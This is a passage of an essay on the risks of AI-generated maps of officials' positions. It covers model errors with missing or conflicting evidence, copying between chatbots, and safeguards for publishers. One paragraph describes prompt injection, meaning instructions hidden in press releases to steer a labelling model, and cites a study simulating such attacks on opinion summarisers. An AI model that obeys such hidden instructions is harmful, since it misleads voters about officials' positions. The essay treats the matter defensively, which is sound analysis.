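The Senate talks took place about three months after Mathur reported a wide split between the parties, so a map doesn't stop senators who already want to cooperate. It is more likely to mislead people with less direct knowledge, such as new members, donors and reporters.

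### Silence, vagueness and contradiction

When a map leaves an official blank, readers may conclude that she doesn't care about AI. Advocates and reporters may then contact other officials instead, so she has fewer occasions to state a position and stays blank. Nobody has measured this loop for maps, but there is good evidence on what current models do when they have to report a political position without clear evidence.

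Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where seven German and eight Dutch parties stood on issues in the countries' 2025 elections. The issues and the parties' own explanations came from official voting-advice websites. The researchers gave each model a passage of evidence, either clear or altered in a controlled way. Three smaller models then checked every answer with yes-or-no questions about whether it was faithful to the evidence, neutral in tone and suitably certain. The table gives the average share of these checks that the models passed on the German election.

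| Evidence given to the model | Nearest case on a map of officials | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | She stated her position | 97% |
| Clear, but buried among irrelevant passages | Her remark is deep in a transcript | About 97% |
| Removed | She has said nothing | 86% |
| Rewritten to be vague | She hedged | 85% |
| Joined by a conflicting passage | Her statements disagree | 80% |

When the evidence was removed, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually said the evidence was missing but answered from memory. Those answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. That accuracy is fairly reassuring for voters asking about famous parties after a recent election, but much less so for anyone asking about a first-term member of the House, about whom a model may remember little except her party.

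When the evidence was vague, the models told the reader about its limits in only 61% of cases, and about a quarter of the answers added unsupported claims. When two passages conflicted, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever came first, but only in the German test. They also toned down the parties' language, which on a map could make fierce opposition look like mild concern.

The scores have limits because no person validated the judging models and a small unsupported detail counted the same as an invented argument. The conflicting passages also came from other parties, whereas an official who has changed her mind contradicts her own earlier statements, often with dates that show which came first. Even so, Peters and colleagues isolate the cases in which a map most needs a careful model, and the models did worst on them.

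### Labels that officials have to defend

A map can put an official on the defensive over words she never said or a label she rejects. An opponent can quote the entry in an advertisement, and her staff must then choose between ignoring it and repeating it to deny it. The false quotation that the *New York Times* attributed to Pierre Poilievre shows how plausible an error can look, and the replies to Mathur show that offices care about even mild labels.

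The larger worry is that an official might change her position to escape a label. A Democrat who spends a week insisting that she isn't "anti-AI" may find it harder to support a licensing bill a month later. This is conjecture, and the pressure can also do some good. Dave Min's objection to his label led to a longer public statement than the one Mathur had started with.

Correct labels can also mislead voters. *Heuristic Projection* (2024), by David Broockman, Aaron Kaufman and Gabriel Lenz, found that when an interest group voters disagreed with rated their representative highly, the voters often assumed the group shared their views and approved of the representative more. Similarly, an "A" from an AI safety group, shown without the policy it rewards, could please a voter who wants no regulation at all.

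Election law gives officials little help against mistaken maps. In June Canada banned knowingly spreading false information about election activities or voting in order to disrupt an election. That ban almost certainly doesn't cover an honest mistake about a candidate's policy, and it probably shouldn't, since punishing such mistakes would deter people from publishing maps.

### Staff who write for the labeller

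If grades on a map start to affect donations or press coverage, staff will learn which statements earn good grades. On Amram's map, statements that take catastrophic risk seriously earn an A or B. A press secretary can add one to a newsletter in a minute without the member changing how they vote. An office that fears looking alarmist can remove a frank remark from its website.

A cruder method is prompt injection, which means writing instructions for the model into the text. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulated such attacks on models that summarise a group's opinions, using data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment. The attacks were designed to amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus, and their success depended on the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric. A congressional office that hid commands in its press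 releases would risk an embarrassing discovery, so offices are more likely to try to influence the labeller through ordinary phrasing.

When officials word their statements with the labeller in mind, the result is sometimes harmless or even welcome, because voters and reporters can later quote those statements as commitments. The practice does harm when the map gives a statement as much weight as a vote or a bill, because the official then gets the credit without doing anything.

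### When the next model reads the map

The best evidence for this harm comes from the Quebec election of 5 October 2026. Three days later, researchers from McGill University described their findings to a parliamentary committee. *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports Aengus Bridgman's estimate that 40% of Quebec voters had asked chatbots for election information. Almost all the province's newsrooms had blocked chatbots from collecting their articles, so the chatbots used other sources. In the last three weeks of the campaign, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from one error-filled hobby website that its owner had built with AI.

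Bridgman's colleague Taylor Owen said that nobody involved had bad intentions. The hobbyist, the newsrooms and the chatbot makers each did something understandable, and together they probably gave many people false information. The researchers did not show how many votes this changed. Agence Science-Presse's *L'IA et les élections* (2026) concluded that AI-made content had less effect on the Quebec election than people had feared, though that conclusion is about such content in general, not chatbots' answers.

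A position map is a convenient source for a chatbot because it is free, public and has a name in every row, but the chatbot may not mention where a label came from. Bridgman and Owen (2026) found in *AI News Audit* that 52% of chatbot answers included a link to a Canadian page, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the researchers asked directly for the outlet, the chatbots named it 74–97% of the time. A user who hears that a senator "opposes AI regulation" may therefore not know that the claim rests on one model's reading of one interview.

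Copying also makes the usual check, comparing two maps, less reliable. Suppose two maps each label officials as supporters or opponents, and each is 90% right. If the second map's model finds the first map online and copies 40% of its entries, the maps will agree more often, but a larger share of the labels they agree on will be wrong.

| | Maps made independently | Second map copies 40% of entries |
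|---|---|---|
| Entries on which the maps agree | 82% | 89% |
| Wrong entries among those | 1.2% | 5.2% |

Corrections spread less reliably than errors. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots repeated false claims before and after it published fact-checks of those claims. Companies can fix individual mistakes when they hear of them. During a Canadian byelection, a chatbot sent people who wanted to volunteer for the Liberal candidate Braeden Caley to a Conservative office, and Caley said the company was very helpful once his campaign reported the error. But someone has to notice a mistake first, and officials cannot see the private conversations in which a chatbot misstates their positions.

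### The case for publishing maps

People without a map still guess officials' positions, usually from their party. In the earlier example of a bill that split Republicans evenly, guessing by party was right only 65% of the time. A map that is right 85% of the time would be wrong less than half as often.

Maps are also the only affordable way to cover officials whom nobody writes about. In Toronto's municipal election in October, the lawyer Eric Apps had ten candidates to choose from in his ward and knew none of them. *Why some Ontario voters are turning to AI chatbots* (Mohsen, 2026) reports that Apps asked Claude for the leading candidates and their policies on bike lanes, housing and property taxes. Voters will ask chatbots such questions whether or not anyone publishes a careful map, and a published map can at least show the quotations it is based on.

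Chatbots' own answers are a poor substitute for a published map, which gives everyone the same answer and so lets critics find its errors. The rights group Liberties gave ChatGPT and Gemini five sets of beliefs, each matching one party in Hungary's 2026 election, and asked which party to vote for. The results were not reproducible, so two voters with the same views could get different advice. In Quebec, ChatGPT recommended a party one day and declined to recommend one the next.

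Lists made by hand contain mistakes too, as Mathur's changes after hearing from offices suggest, though some of those changes may have been concessions to staff. They also tend to have shorter notes, because recording a source for every entry takes time that a program can save.

In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered 2,346 legislators a free online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it, and those who did became no more accurate about their constituents. Legislators may also ignore maps of policy positions, whether or not they are accurate, so the harms through advocates, donors and chatbots seem more serious than any direct effect on Congress.

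### Practices that answer the harms

Different mistakes call for different safeguards, and each leaves something unsolved.

| Harm | What the publisher can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates approach the wrong people | Print the quotation, date and exact target beside the label, and check a random sample of "opponents" by hand | Supporters who have said nothing in public |
| An exaggerated party split | Label with the speaker hidden, choose targets that divide members in different places, and show the spread within each party | Headlines that quote only the averages |
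| Readers take silence for indifference | Write "no statement found" with the search date, and give no colour or number | Readers who guess from party |
| Officials defend a false label | Send each office its entry before publication, and keep a dated list of corrections | Copies of the old entry elsewhere |
| Staff write for the labeller | Record votes and bills separately from statements, and remove hidden text before a model reads a page | Sincere-sounding statements with nothing behind them |
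| Another model repeats the map | Put the source, date and doubt in the same cell as the label | Chatbots that drop all three |

The random check of opponents, listed in the first row, can catch errors that users never report. If a person reads 50 randomly chosen entries labelled "opposition" and finds none wrong, the error rate among all entries with that label is probably below 6%.

Each entry should also carry an expiry date, because in the study described earlier, dating documents did little to stop models from relying on outdated ones. A publisher could write "checked 4 December 2026, valid until the bill's text changes" and withdraw the entry when it does. That rule would have removed every July label for the FRONTIER Act.

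Critics need to see the model's prompt to find its flaws, but officials' staff could use it to game the map by tuning their press releases. A reasonable compromise is to publish the prompt with each edition's results, after the cut-off date for that edition's statements. Staff could still tune statements for the next edition, so the map should never let statements outweigh votes.

Anyone making a new map should exclude other maps from the model's search and work from the officials' own words. Otherwise the new map repeats the other maps' errors and appears to confirm them.

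The most direct safeguard is to ask officials for their positions before an election. Germany's official voting-advice site, the Wahl-O-Mat, does this with parties, and *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) collected the official answers of 67 parties to 418 statements from eleven elections. Members of Congress have less reason to answer a volunteer's questionnaire, as Mathur's response rate shows. A news organisation or civic body with a large audience would have a better chance of getting answers, and refusals would also be worth reporting.

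Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* proposes independent audits of the quality of chatbots' voting advice and of the policies behind it. Bridgman told the Canadian committee that companies could require a model to make more effort on questions about democracy, as they already do for some safety questions. Either measure would reduce the harm from a mistaken map more widely than a correction on the map's own page.

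Publishing standards don't help with private maps, such as the tool built by a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, because a lawmaker can't correct an entry she never sees. Her best protection is to post dated statements of her position on named bills on her own website, so that a search for her views finds her own words.
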